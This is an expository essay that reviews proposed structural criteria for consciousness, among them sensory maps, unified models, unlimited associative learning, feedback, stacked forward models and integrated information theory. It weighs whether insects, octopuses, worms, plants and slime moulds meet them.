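Searching plants for electrical feedback is worthwhile only if feedback is related to experience. Feedback is one of several proposed structural criteria for consciousness, which are features of anatomy or internal organisation that would show which organisms are conscious. Some criteria specify a kind of brain circuit, and others specify a kind of learning, on the assumption that such learning requires a certain internal organisation.

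A structure is sufficient for consciousness if every organism that has it is conscious, and necessary if every conscious organism has it. A sufficient structure can identify conscious organisms, but its absence doesn't show that an organism lacks consciousness unless the structure is also necessary. Most of the proposals began as claims about sufficiency, though some of their proponents have since ruled out consciousness in some organisms as well.

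### Mapped senses and newly learned actions

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt proposed one criterion for each of the two aspects of primary consciousness, mental images and feelings. According to Mallatt and colleagues, an organism meets the criterion for images if it uses several senses to map its surroundings and its own body. In such a map, neighbouring points in the world or on the skin correspond to neighbouring groups of neurons, and each stage between the sense organ and the higher brain preserves this arrangement.

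Feinberg and Mallatt assume that an organism with these maps experiences them. They reason that detailed maps take energy to build, so an organism that has them will use them, for instance to guide its movements. This is a good reason to think the organism uses its maps, but it leaves open whether the organism experiences them.

The criterion for feelings is that reward or punishment can teach the organism a completely new whole-body action. A rat that learns to walk to a lever and press it for food meets this criterion, but a severed spinal cord that learns to keep a leg raised does not. Feinberg and Mallatt regard the rat's behaviour as showing two signs of feeling, because the food first attracts the rat and the memory of it later motivates the rat to act.

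Under either criterion, all vertebrates, all arthropods and the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) count as conscious, and no other organisms do. Mallatt and colleagues infer that consciousness evolved three times, because the last common ancestor of these groups probably had no brain.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, object that sensory maps also converge in the spinal cords of mammals and the midbrains of fish, and they think neither can feel. The spinal cord is the better counterexample, because both sides assume it does not feel. Feinberg and Mallatt could answer that the cord maps only the body, while their criterion also requires a map of the surroundings. The fish example will persuade only people who already doubt that fish feel, and Feinberg and Mallatt count fish as conscious.

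### A model of the moving body

The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that human experience depends on the midbrain and nearby structures, which lie beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron extended this argument to insects in their 2016 paper *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*.

1. In humans, the midbrain and the structures connected to it are sufficient for experience, even without the cortex.
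2. They are sufficient because they combine information about the surroundings, the body's movements and the body's needs into one model, from the animal's own point of view.
3. Insect brains produce a model of the same kind.
4. Therefore, insects have experience.

The evidence for the first step comes largely from brain damage and anaesthesia. Damage to the cortex can remove particular kinds of experience, but Klein and Barron find no part of the cortex that is reliably needed to have any experience at all. Damage to the midbrain does affect the capacity for experience, and renewed activity below the cortex predicts when people will emerge from anaesthesia or a coma. Merker reported that children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex, responded to some of what was happening around them.

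For the second step, Klein and Barron point out that a moving animal has to separate changes in the world from changes caused by its own movement. If an animal turns 10 degrees to the left, a still scene sweeps 10 degrees to the right across its eyes. If an object sweeps 15 degrees to the right, the object itself has moved 5 degrees. An animal could make this correction separately for each sense, but making it once, in a model that all the senses share, is more efficient. In vertebrates, the roof of the midbrain combines sight, hearing and touch in this way. Nearby structures add information about hunger and other needs, and help select an action.

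Insects have structures that seem to serve similar functions. The central complex, which contains the fruit fly's compass, processes spatial information and corrects for the insect's own movement. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned, and small clusters of neurons adjust its responses when it is hungry or tired. Merker doubted that insects qualified because, according to a 1989 account, the nerve clusters in each body segment select the insect's actions. Klein and Barron reply that this account is outdated, since small lesions near the central complex can leave an insect unable to initiate its own movements.

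Key and colleagues dispute the first step. Rodents and primates that lose the superior colliculus, the part of the midbrain roof most important to Merker's theory, still see fairly well, but people who lose the primary visual cortex become blind. They add that children with hydranencephaly often keep some cortex, and that Merker described impressions of only five such children, without brain scans or systematic tests.

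The finding about the colliculus shows at most that the colliculus is not necessary for sight, and Klein and Barron's argument doesn't require it to be. Blindness from damage to the cortex is more relevant, because these patients have an intact midbrain and yet do not see. Klein and Barron answer that the cortex contributes much of what people experience, while the midbrain provides the capacity to experience anything. This answer is reasonable, because a person blinded by damage to the cortex is still conscious. However, it makes the argument depend heavily on evidence from people with almost no cortex, and Key and colleagues are right that this evidence is thin.

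### Comparing needs that don't add up

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe the required model more abstractly. They think it has to put sensations, needs and remembered values into a common form, so that the animal can estimate what each possible action would achieve for each of its needs. They no longer think it has to resemble a simple map.

Suppose a bee can visit one of three flower patches. The first offers 10 units of nectar, the second 10 units of pollen, and the third 4 units of each. If the bee gives nectar a weight of w and pollen a weight of 1 − w, the patches score

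10w, 10(1 − w) and 4

Whatever w is, one of the first two patches scores at least 5, so a bee that adds up weighted values will never choose the mixed patch. But the mixed patch is the best choice if the colony urgently needs some of both. To choose it, the bee has to keep the two values separate and compare them more flexibly.

Klein and Barron argue that *C. elegans* cannot do this because its drives operate largely in parallel and inhibit one another, which they take to amount to a weighted sum. They also think slime moulds and pea plants are unlikely to have the right kind of process. But they say the brain process responsible is still unknown, and they allow different views of how abstractly to define it. We can't be sure which organisms lack the process until someone specifies it more precisely.

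### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a single ability that would show a lineage has completed the evolutionary transition to consciousness. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) begin with eight features that they expect most researchers to accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. An organism with all eight shares information widely among its internal systems, binds features into objects, attends selectively, represents the world and its body, combines information over time, assigns value, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from other things.

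They then argue that all eight are necessary for one kind of learning, which has five components.

- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as an object that is black and yellow and buzzes.
- **Novel stimuli.** The pattern can be one that triggers no reflex and that the animal has never associated with anything.
- **Second-order conditioning.** A learned signal can give meaning to another signal. If a tone has come to predict food, a light that precedes the tone can come to predict food too.
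- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can learn even if the signal stops before the outcome begins.
- **Flexible values.** The animal adapts quickly when an outcome becomes better or worse.

This learning is called "unlimited" because no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it. For example, if an animal can distinguish 30 features, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion possible patterns.

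Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish can learn this way. The evidence is incomplete because researchers have usually tested the components separately. Honeybees can learn new visual patterns and manage second-order conditioning with odours. They also seem capable of trace conditioning with odours, but some of the odour may linger until the outcome begins.

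Unlike most of the other proposals, this one makes predictions that researchers can test in people, who can report what they experienced. In *masking*, a second image quickly follows the first and can stop people from noticing it. Birch and colleagues predict that people cannot use an unnoticed image for trace conditioning or for second-order conditioning with compound patterns, though simpler learning may still occur. They make the same prediction for people with blindsight, who can respond to objects in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them.

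Simpler learning can occur without awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments in which people learned to fear stimuli they had not consciously perceived. It would seriously weaken the proposal if people could also use such stimuli for all five kinds of learning, and support it if they could not. Even then, bees might learn in the same ways through an unconscious process that humans lack.

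Birch and colleagues treat this learning as a positive marker of consciousness, not a necessary condition for it. It can make a case for consciousness in some animals without showing that any others lack it. They think it is absent in nematodes such as *C. elegans*, but by their own account this would not show that nematodes feel nothing.

### Feedback between stages of processing

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory began with human vision. Signals from the eye pass quickly through a series of visual areas in the cortex, and each area extracts more complex features than the one before. Lamme argues that this first sweep is unconscious, and that people see something consciously only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the two continue to interact.

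Masking lets researchers compare how the same brain responds to an image when the person sees it and when they do not. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme reported in 2007 that a mask disrupts feedback signals. This supports a link between feedback and conscious vision in humans, but it cannot show whether every conscious organism needs feedback.

Mallatt and colleagues call recurrent signalling a prerequisite for consciousness, which would count against plant consciousness because nobody has found electrical feedback in plants. But the same criterion creates a problem for their view that *C. elegans* is unconscious. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, describe the roughly 800 connections that researchers find in every adult worm. About 45% carry signals forward from sensory neurons towards the neurons that control movement, 35% link neurons of the same class, and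 20% carry signals back.

The worm therefore has feedback, so a criterion that excludes it must require more feedback or a particular kind. Mallatt and colleagues say that the feedback must be extensive but give no threshold. Even a large amount of feedback may not be enough. In the human visual pathway, feedback connections outnumber forward ones, yet Zalucki and colleagues argue that the primary visual cortex does not produce visual experience by itself.

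### Brian Key's stacked predictions

Brian Key and his co-authors instead look for a circuit that is necessary for experience. They argue that an animal feels a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. To be aware in this sense, the brain must be able to predict what the processing will produce.

Suppose a sensory pathway receives an input S and produces a response R. A separate circuit, called a forward model, receives a copy of S and calculates a prediction:

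R₁ = f(S)

Another region compares the prediction with the actual response and sends back the error, R − R₁, which the model uses to improve. Key and colleagues do not think one model is enough, because the human cerebellum uses forward models to control movement and people can be aware without a cerebellum. They also require a second model, which uses S and information from the rest of the brain to make a prediction, R₂, of the first model's output. Its error is R₁ − R₂. The second model then broadcasts its prediction widely.

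Even this arrangement is not sufficient. Key and colleagues describe all of its stages as preconscious and do not say what turns the final prediction into experience. They can therefore use the criterion to rule out consciousness in an animal but not to establish it. They conclude that fruit flies and other insects with similar brains cannot feel pain. Key has reached the same conclusion about fish.

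Key and Brown (2018), in *Designing Brains for Pain*, also exclude octopuses, partly because of experiments in which octopuses learned to reject an object paired with an electric shock. After surgeons removed a group of brain lobes called the inferior frontal system, the octopuses no longer rejected the object, and when shocked they swam away still gripping it. Key and Brown infer that pain does not drive the learning, because the animals still reacted strongly to the shock but did not learn from it.

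This inference is weak because the operation may have destroyed the ability to connect the shock with the object, or to let go of the object, while leaving the pain intact. A person who cannot learn which switch gives a shock may still feel every shock. Key and Brown make a stronger case that the learning alone does not establish pain, particularly because a severed octopus arm can reject food soaked in a noxious chemical.

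*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers injected acetic acid into an arm of each octopus. The octopuses groomed that arm and learned to avoid the chamber associated with the injection. They also came to prefer a chamber in which they received the local anaesthetic lidocaine, while octopuses that had not been injected with acid did not. This suggests that lidocaine brought relief. But no group received acid and then saline instead of lidocaine, so the preference may have had another cause.

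*Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* reports a more general argument from critics of Key's view of fish, that there is no evidence that the human neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, is more closely tied to consciousness than other brain regions. Key and colleagues can answer that their criterion for consciousness is a kind of computation, which need not occur in a neocortex. But then they cannot rule out consciousness in fish just because fish lack a neocortex. They would also have to show that no other part of the fish brain can perform the computation.

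### The criteria applied to six organisms

The table applies the criteria to a plant, a slime mould and four animals. "Judged absent" means that supporters of the criterion infer from anatomy or behaviour that the organism does not meet it. "Untested" means that neither supporters nor critics cite a direct test.

| Criterion | Pea | *Physarum* | *C. elegans* | Jellyfish | Bee | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
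| Maps from several senses | Untested | Untested | Judged absent | Untested | Present | Present |
| Learning new whole-body actions | Untested | Untested | Disputed | Only limited learning found | Present | Present |
| Unified model for choosing actions | Judged absent | Judged absent | Disputed | Judged absent | Probably present | Untested |
| Unlimited associative learning | Untested | Untested | Judged absent | Untested | Probably present | Probably present |
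| Feedback between stages | None found | Untested | Present | Untested | Present | Untested |
| Two stacked forward models | Excluded (no neurons) | Excluded (no neurons) | Untested | Untested | Judged absent | Judged absent |

As far as anyone knows, the pea and *Physarum* meet none of the criteria, but few of their entries come from experiments. Key's criterion excludes them automatically because it assumes that experience requires neural processing.

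Klein and Barron do not count jellyfish as conscious because the animals have no central control system. Even in box jellyfish, separate sense organs steer the animal by adjusting nearby parts of the bell. Søvik and Perry (2016) reach the same conclusion by requiring a central nervous system, which evolved only in the Bilateria, the group of animals with matching left and right sides. Neither argument depends on how much a jellyfish can learn.

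The worm is the hardest of the six to classify. In 2016 Klein and Barron excluded it, arguing that it has no spatial senses and searches at random when hungry. Mallatt and colleagues also exclude it, although they do not regard its search as random. Zalucki and colleagues argue that the worm should qualify as conscious by Klein and Barron's standard. They cite a 2021 experiment in which worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze, using touch and their sense of body position, and took the same route after the food cues were gone.

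However, a worm could pass this test without a map by learning which way to turn at the junction. Researchers could check for this by starting trained worms from the opposite side of the junction. A worm that had learned only a turn would then go to the wrong arm, while one that knew where the food had been would turn the other way. Smells and textures would have to be the same throughout the maze so that the worm could not follow them.

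### What the criteria take for granted

Mallatt and colleagues call their two criteria assumptions. Klein and Barron (2025) also say they start by assuming that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness, and Key and colleagues call their own starting premises contestable. Birch and colleagues rely on a list of eight features that they expect most researchers to accept, but some will not. Supporters of higher-order theories, for example, hold that a creature is conscious only if it can represent its own mental states, and none of the eight features guarantees that ability.

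Klein and Barron defend their approach by comparing it to the work of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who assumed that chromosomes were involved in inheritance. He used this assumption to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carried genes. Scientists often have to start this way. But Morgan could test his explanation by breeding flies and counting their offspring, and nobody can check in a similar way whether a bee has experience. Tests on people, such as the masking experiments that Birch and colleagues propose, are the nearest substitute.

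Assumptions about particular organisms also influence how strict researchers make their criteria. Feinberg and Mallatt deliberately set their standard for learning above what a severed spinal cord can do. Zalucki and colleagues point out that Ginsburg and Jablonka's looser 2007 definition would have included *C. elegans*. Researchers can reasonably adjust a criterion to fit clear cases, but a criterion adjusted to exclude an organism is not independent evidence that the organism lacks experience.

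### From sufficient to necessary

The abstract of Barron and Klein's original paper, *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), describes an integrated representation of the world from the animal's own perspective as "sufficient for subjective experience", but not as necessary. If this is true and insects have such a representation, they are conscious, but it doesn't follow that a jellyfish or a pea without one is not.

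Yet in their other 2016 paper, Klein and Barron write that without the right centralised integration and modelling, "an organism cannot be conscious". This makes the structure necessary as well. In *What is it like to be a bee?*, Barron and Klein (2018) similarly suggest that evolution has sometimes removed consciousness. Their example is parasitic worms that no longer move about freely and have lost the brain structures that, on this theory, support a first-person perspective.

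Klein and Barron can defend the stronger claim by arguing that experience always involves a perspective, which requires this kind of model. But that is a further premise about experience, and the evidence from brain damage does not establish it. An organism might have a vague good or bad feeling without locating anything in space. Feinberg and Mallatt's distinction between feelings and mental images allows for this, although they think the two occur in the same animals.

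Key's argument has a similar gap. Key and colleagues argue that experience requires stacked forward models, and they cite evidence that lesions to the relevant circuits disrupt awareness. This evidence can show that human brains, and others built like them, need those circuits, but not that every brain would need them to produce experience. Key and colleagues accept that they have not proved insects incapable of experience. They say they aim to show that nobody has enough evidence to reject the assumption that insects lack it.

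### When anatomy misleads

An animal can have a brain region without having the ability associated with that region in humans. Chimpanzees have counterparts of the areas that humans use for speech, but they do not talk. Key and colleagues attribute the absence of speech in nonhuman primates to the lack of a circuit linking the voice to rhythmic jaw movements. An anatomist who looked only for the large regions could easily predict, wrongly, that chimpanzees talk.

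Structural criteria can also be too narrow. Birds lack a layered neocortex like that of mammals, but *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* reports that fibre tracing in pigeons and barn owls has revealed repeated column-like circuits and two-way connections. Size can mislead too. Klein and Barron note that the nucleus accumbens, part of the human reward system, is larger than an entire honeybee brain, yet a bee performs some of the same functions with just a few neurons.

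For these reasons, all sides now say they care about function more than gross anatomy. This is an improvement, but it makes the criteria harder to apply. An anatomist can see whether an animal has a neocortex, but to find out whether it has a unified model or a stacked forward model, researchers have to work out what its circuits do. They may also disagree about how similar two processes must be to count as the same.

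### How much the agreement is worth

Three of the proposals attribute consciousness to much the same animals. Mallatt and colleagues treat the agreement between their two criteria as support for both. They add that although neither criterion includes mobility, the two together select the most mobile groups of animals, as many researchers would expect. Birch and colleagues note that Feinberg and Mallatt took a very different route to a similar view of when consciousness evolved.

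Agreement between criteria is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If two criteria each give the wrong answer one time in five, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in 25. If a shared assumption causes all the errors, both will be wrong one time in five.

Supporters of all the proposals start from humans or other vertebrates and look for similar abilities in other organisms. They also rely on one another's work. Mallatt and colleagues, for instance, cite Barron and Klein when they classify *C. elegans* as unconscious. Detailed maps, flexible learning and unified control of movement are also likely to occur together, because an active animal with a complex brain benefits from all three. Agreement among the proposals is therefore good evidence that these abilities tend to evolve together, but much weaker evidence that they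 produce experience.

Key also starts from the human brain but excludes the bee and the octopus. The difference arises mainly because Key places human experience in the cortex, while Merker, Klein and Barron place the basic capacity for it lower in the brain. Chittka and colleagues acknowledge that, even for people, researchers have not agreed on which combination of cognition and brain activity produces consciousness. Better evidence about people with very little cortex, including brain scans and careful tests of what they can perceive, could therefore change the case for insects more than another experiment on bees would.

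## Theories that do not require a nervous system

Most researchers who have proposed structural criteria for consciousness started with brains, but others started with the living cell or with how any system's parts affect one another. Some of these other theorists conclude that plants and slime moulds are conscious.

### Fechner's strings and flutes

Gustav Fechner, the German physicist who founded the experimental study of sensation, argued in *Nanna* (1848) that plants feel. He answered the objection that they have no nerves by suggesting that nerves may be only one way of producing sensation, just as a violin needs strings to make music but a flute does not. He also asked why feeling alone should depend on nerves, when plants feed and breathe without them.

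*G. T. Fechner (1848)* (Parovel, 2026) translates and defends parts of Fechner's book. Fechner thought that a lily's feelings would differ from a cat's. Without memory or anticipation, a plant would live entirely in the present, but its sensations might be more intense than a person's. It would also sense with its whole body, so that in a wind it would be "a whole eardrum". He thought a plant could feel only if all its parts were closely connected. He compared animals to "monarchical beehives" and plants to "republican anthills", because a brain connects an animal's parts, while a plant's parts are connected without a centre.

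Fechner argued that plants might feel without nerves, just as a flute makes sound without the strings a violin needs. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of nerves as proof that plants feel nothing. But it isn't evidence that they do feel, since we can hear a flute and have no independent way to detect a plant's sensations. For positive evidence, Fechner turned to behaviour, such as a toothwort that fell down a mine and grew a stem 20 metres long towards the light, when its stems normally reach 20 to 30 cm. He saw a psychic drive in this, but growth towards light would look the same without one.

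Botanists of the time rejected Fechner's book as unscientific, and psychologists dismissed it as too spiritual. Wound signals and hormones show that a plant's parts affect one another, and it would count against Fechner's view if they barely did. His own comparison with an anthill raises a harder problem, because every ant might feel something without the anthill feeling anything.

### The cellular basis of consciousness

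Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) hold in *The CBC theory and its entailments* that all living things are conscious and nothing else is. Under their cellular basis of consciousness (CBC) theory, even a bacterium is aware of itself and has sensations that feel good or bad.

Reber and his colleagues have two main arguments for placing consciousness in the first cells. The first is that bacteria find their way, store information and cooperate in colonies, and they find it inconceivable that a collection of "dumb" genetic mechanisms could produce these abilities. Each would have had to evolve separately, whereas a sentient first cell would account for them together. The second is that if consciousness first appeared in a later animal, such as a bird, someone would have to explain how it arose in the descendants of animals that had none. They call this the emergentist's dilemma, and starting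 with conscious cells avoids it for animals.

Structure still matters in this theory, but at the scale of the cell. A conscious cell needs an outer membrane, a cell-wide apparatus for receiving and assessing information (the "senome"), and memories it can retrieve and use. According to the theory, only living cells have all three.

Reber's theory, as first published, did not include plants. In *Sentient plants?*, a later reply to critics, he reports that Calvo accused him of a bias towards animals for leaving them out. By 2023, the theory's stated consequences included plant consciousness. The supporting evidence was plant learning, communication and sensitivity to anaesthetics, all of which have other possible explanations.

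A *Physarum* plasmodium is a single cell, so under the theory it should be a single subject, however large it grows. But plasmodia can regrow from pieces and fuse, so if the theory is right, an experimenter can turn one subject into several by cutting up a plasmodium, and can merge them again by putting the pieces side by side.

Plants raise the more difficult question of how many conscious cells make one subject. Reber and colleagues describe a human mind as an "aggregation" of the consciousnesses of individual cells. William James explained in 1890 why aggregation is not enough. If twelve men each think as hard as they can about a different word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

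Reber and colleagues reply, in effect, that cells communicate, and that each knows that the others know. This might explain how cells cooperate. But if James's twelve men told one another their words, each man would know the whole sentence, and there would still be no thirteenth mind. The theory therefore leaves unclear whether an oak is one subject, a vast number of subjects, or both.

The same gap is a problem when explaining human consciousness. In their 2024 rebuttal, Robinson and colleagues cite the objection that reflexes, subliminal perception and other unconscious processes would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. This objection is too strong, because a neuron might have experiences that the person does not share. But there must then be a rule that determines which cells contribute to the person's mind. According to Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, people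 can be conscious without a cerebellum, even though it holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If a mind were just an aggregate of conscious cells, losing so many of them should make a difference to it.

Robinson and colleagues also dispute the evidence from bacteria. A swimming bacterium steers by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment earlier. A few reactions carry out this comparison, and fairly simple equations describe them. Chance differences in protein levels explain why two bacteria behave differently in the same conditions. Bacteria can also seem to anticipate events, for instance where oxygen and temperature tend to change together. Natural selection has built in this link, as it has for birds that migrate before the cold, and no individual has learned it. Robinson and colleagues find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn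 by association.

They conclude that the equations leave "no place for consciousness". This goes too far, because a complete set of equations for a human brain would have no obvious place for it either. But their account undermines the claim that only sentience could explain what bacteria do. They also object that Reber and colleagues use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. This is a serious fault, because any evidence that a cell processes information then counts as evidence that it feels.

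The theory also faces the emergentist's dilemma, though at the origin of life rather than the origin of brains. Reber and colleagues admit that they still have to explain how the first sentient cell arose from chemistry that was not sentient.

It is hard to name an observation that would count against the theory. Reber has conceded that he did not originally provide supporting data, and he and his co-authors write that consciousness is by definition "unsuited to outside measurement". Proof that bacteria cannot learn would remove one reason for believing the theory but would not contradict it, because according to the theory, cells are conscious simply because they are alive.

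### What phi measures

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, does not refer to cells or neurons. Tononi starts from features that every experience is supposed to have and works out what kind of physical system could account for them. One feature is unity. As Tononi and Koch put it, seeing the word "honeymoon" is not the same as seeing "honey" on the left plus "moon" on the right. They infer that a conscious system must be a unified whole, meaning that it affects its own past and future states in ways that its parts, taken separately, do not. Phi (Φ) measures how far the whole exceeds its parts.

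A simplified calculation shows the idea. Take two switches, each either on or off, so that the pair has four possible states. Suppose first that each switch always keeps its own setting. The present state of the pair then reveals exactly which of the four states came before, which is 2 bits of information. But each switch alone reveals 1 bit about its own past, so the whole exceeds its parts by

2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

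Now suppose that each switch copies the other's last setting. The pair's present state still reveals its previous state exactly. A single switch, however, reveals only what its partner was doing and nothing about its own past, so the difference is

2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

The full theory also considers future states and every way of dividing the system, and uses the division that makes the least difference. A network whose signals travel only forward has a phi of zero, because its later stages have no effect on its earlier ones. The pattern of connections can matter far more than the number of parts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks of six on-off units each. Phi is 0.48 for the network with mostly forward connections and 11,452 for the one with rich two-way connections.

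### Why only the maximum counts

Cells, tissues and whole organisms overlap, so the theory needs a rule to decide which of them is conscious. Under this rule, called exclusion, a system is conscious only if it is more integrated than every system that overlaps with it. (Strictly, the theory compares systems on a related quantity, and uses phi for the amount of experience in the system that scores highest.) The invented scores below show how much this rule affects which system counts as conscious.

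| One cell | One growing tip | Whole plant | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Each cell separately |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Each tip, but not its cells |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | The plant, but not its tips or cells |

The theory could therefore count a plant as conscious, or count its cells as conscious but not the plant. Unlike the cellular theory, it has an answer to James's problem, because it holds that either the whole is conscious or its parts are, so experiences never combine. Tononi and Koch predict that if traffic between the two halves of a human brain gradually decreased, one experience would suddenly split in two when each half became more integrated than the whole. The same should happen in a plasmodium if someone slowly pinched the tube joining its two halves.

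Tononi and Koch say that a heap of sand and a group of people have no consciousness of their own, and the same would presumably be true of Fechner's anthill. But there would still be some experience within the sand. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that every piece of matter must belong to some system that scores highest, so the theory fills space with tiny, almost empty experiences. They don't consider this a fatal problem, and suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness". For plants, the interesting question is therefore whether any larger system scores highest, and how much it experiences.

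### The case for conscious meristems

Trewavas (2021), in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems as sites of conscious activity*, applies integrated information theory to meristems, the regions at the tips of shoots and roots where cells divide and new tissue forms. Cutting a meristem in half lengthwise stops both halves from working until they regenerate, after which the plant has two shoots or roots instead of one. Trewavas thinks an area of integrated information would behave just this way.

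The cells of a meristem also affect one another by pushing and pulling through their walls, which raises the calcium inside them. Thale cress has at least 250 proteins that can bind calcium, and each cell alters the signals it receives before passing them on. Trewavas compares the resulting calcium oscillations to the two-way signalling in the human brain. On this account, a mature plant contains many conscious meristems joined together.

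In integrated information theory, phi does not depend on whether an influence is electrical. Mechanical pressure, hormones and calcium all count if they act in both directions, so the theory does not require the electrical feedback that, as Mallatt and colleagues object, nobody has found in plants. A process that takes minutes could also qualify, because the theory considers every timescale and selects the one at which the system is most integrated.

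The evidence for high phi is still weak. Many things, including simple machines, stop working when cut in half, and the regrowth of two tips shows that the tissue can repair itself. Neither fact shows how much the intact meristem exceeds its parts. Mallatt and colleagues also note that Calvo uses "information integration" loosely, to mean combining different kinds of information to make a decision. A plant certainly does this, but so can a network that sends signals only forward and has a phi of zero.

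Trewavas's conclusion would also surprise many people who believe in plant consciousness. If each meristem is a separate maximum, neither the whole plant nor any individual cell in its meristems is conscious. Yet Trewavas also cites Reber's theory, on which each of those cells is conscious.

In 2021, Jon Mallatt and several co-authors made a related objection to a paper by Calvo, Baluška and Trewavas, who had cited integrated information theory in support of plant consciousness. The three had assumed that all cells are conscious and that only living things are. Integrated information theory contradicts the second assumption because it allows consciousness in various nonliving systems, so Mallatt's group concluded that it cannot help the case for plants. The two views are indeed inconsistent, but an advocate could keep the theory and give up the claim that only living things are conscious.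 The objection also does not show that a plant's phi is low.

### Why nobody has measured phi in a plant

No one has calculated phi for a plant or a slime mould. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has calculated it for any real physical system, including a brain, and that the present formulas cannot provide an answer. One reason is that the formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state, but in many descriptions of a real system, the next state also depends on earlier ones. Suppose a researcher describes a Venus flytrap only by the voltage of its cells. The effect of the next touch depends on how recently the last one came, which the present voltage may not show. The theory requires comparing all possible descriptions of a system, but it gives no unique result for descriptions like this one.

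*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which sets out the current version of the theory, describes finding close approximations to phi as a main area of research. Barrett and colleagues reply that a quantity must be well defined before anyone can approximate it. In their view, researchers have so far measured only proxies, which share some of phi's properties but have no known mathematical relation to it in a real brain.

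The most successful proxy for phi is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The score falls reliably in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. A botanist could stimulate a leaf and calculate a similar score, but it would be hard to interpret, because researchers can check the index against people they already know to be conscious or unconscious, and no plant provides such a case. Different proxies for phi also often move in opposite directions when researchers make the same change to a simple model.

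A grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high phi if it is big enough, and critics have treated this as a reason to reject the theory. Barrett and colleagues answer that phi does not measure how rich an experience is, and that the grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space. If this defence works, a high phi for a meristem would not show that the plant had a rich inner life.

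In this theory, consciousness depends entirely on the structure of causes and effects, not on anatomy. The claim about meristems would fail if influence within them ran only one way, or if their cells were more integrated individually than together. The theory also predicts that using a drug to block silent neurons should change what a person experiences, even though brain activity stays the same. This is because a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired, but not once the drug prevents it from firing. If blocking silent neurons never changed experience, that would be strong evidence against the theory itself.

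*A litmus test for plant consciousness* borrows the idea of integration but adds a threshold, which single cells rarely reach. The paper says that if signals in the phloem do not become synchronised enough to pass the threshold, the result would support the sceptics. It is less cautious in saying that a pass would make the argument from anatomy collapse, because a pass would show synchrony, and the threshold's connection to experience would still be an assumption.

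### Consciousness as part of staying alive

Ruan and Li (2024) argue in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* that the theory's basic level describes autonomous systems, or systems that have reached some other critical complexity, more than it describes consciousness. Several theorists, however, connect consciousness with a kind of autonomy, the work an organism does to keep itself alive. Chandaria and colleagues review these proposals, which differ in how strict their requirements are.

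The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks feelings are how we experience the brain's continual estimates of heart rate, blood sugar and other internal conditions, which it makes in order to control the body. Thomas Fuchs thinks the feeling of being alive belongs to the self-regulation of the whole organism, not to a model in the brain. Michael Bennett and co-authors argue that natural selection favours organisms that act to meet their needs, and that states feel like something because they motivate such action.

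The biologist Nick Lane sees the origin of feeling in single cells, which physically sense their own condition through the electric fields across their membranes. Cells and mitochondria pump charged particles across these membranes, which can create a difference of about 150 millivolts across 5 nanometres. The resulting field of 30 million volts per metre is strong enough to affect the shape of proteins in the membrane. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, the field changes and alters thousands of proteins at once.

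Seth's account, as it stands, requires a brain or something that does the same job, so it offers little support for plant consciousness unless plants can be shown to predict their own internal states. Fuchs's and Lane's ideas extend more easily to organisms without a nervous system. A plant regulates its water and sugar, has charged membranes in every cell, and can die, as can a slime mould.

A common objection is that consciousness may have evolved through self-maintenance without requiring it. The case for plants, however, depends on whether self-maintenance is enough for consciousness. If it is only necessary, a plant has met one condition and may still fail others. Coma patients are evidence that it is not enough, because they can digest food and heal wounds for weeks, apparently without experience. Defenders could reply that only certain kinds of regulation count, but they would then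 have to show that plants have those kinds. They could also reply that the patient's cells still feel, but this again raises the problem of how cells make a subject.

Seth's theory would be hard to defend if someone's feelings stayed the same after the brain had lost all information about the body and all control over it. Lane's proposal is harder to test because every living cell maintains a voltage across a membrane, so there are no living cells without that voltage for comparison.

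### Emotion without awareness

Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, accept that plants do not feel but propose that they have emotions. They base this idea on core affect, psychologists' term for a bodily state that varies in pleasantness and activation and that people can consciously feel. In their account, plants have an unfelt counterpart, "emotus plantarum", made up of the electrical and chemical signals that coordinate their responses. These signals travel through the phloem and plasmodesmata, the fine channels that join neighbouring plant cells.

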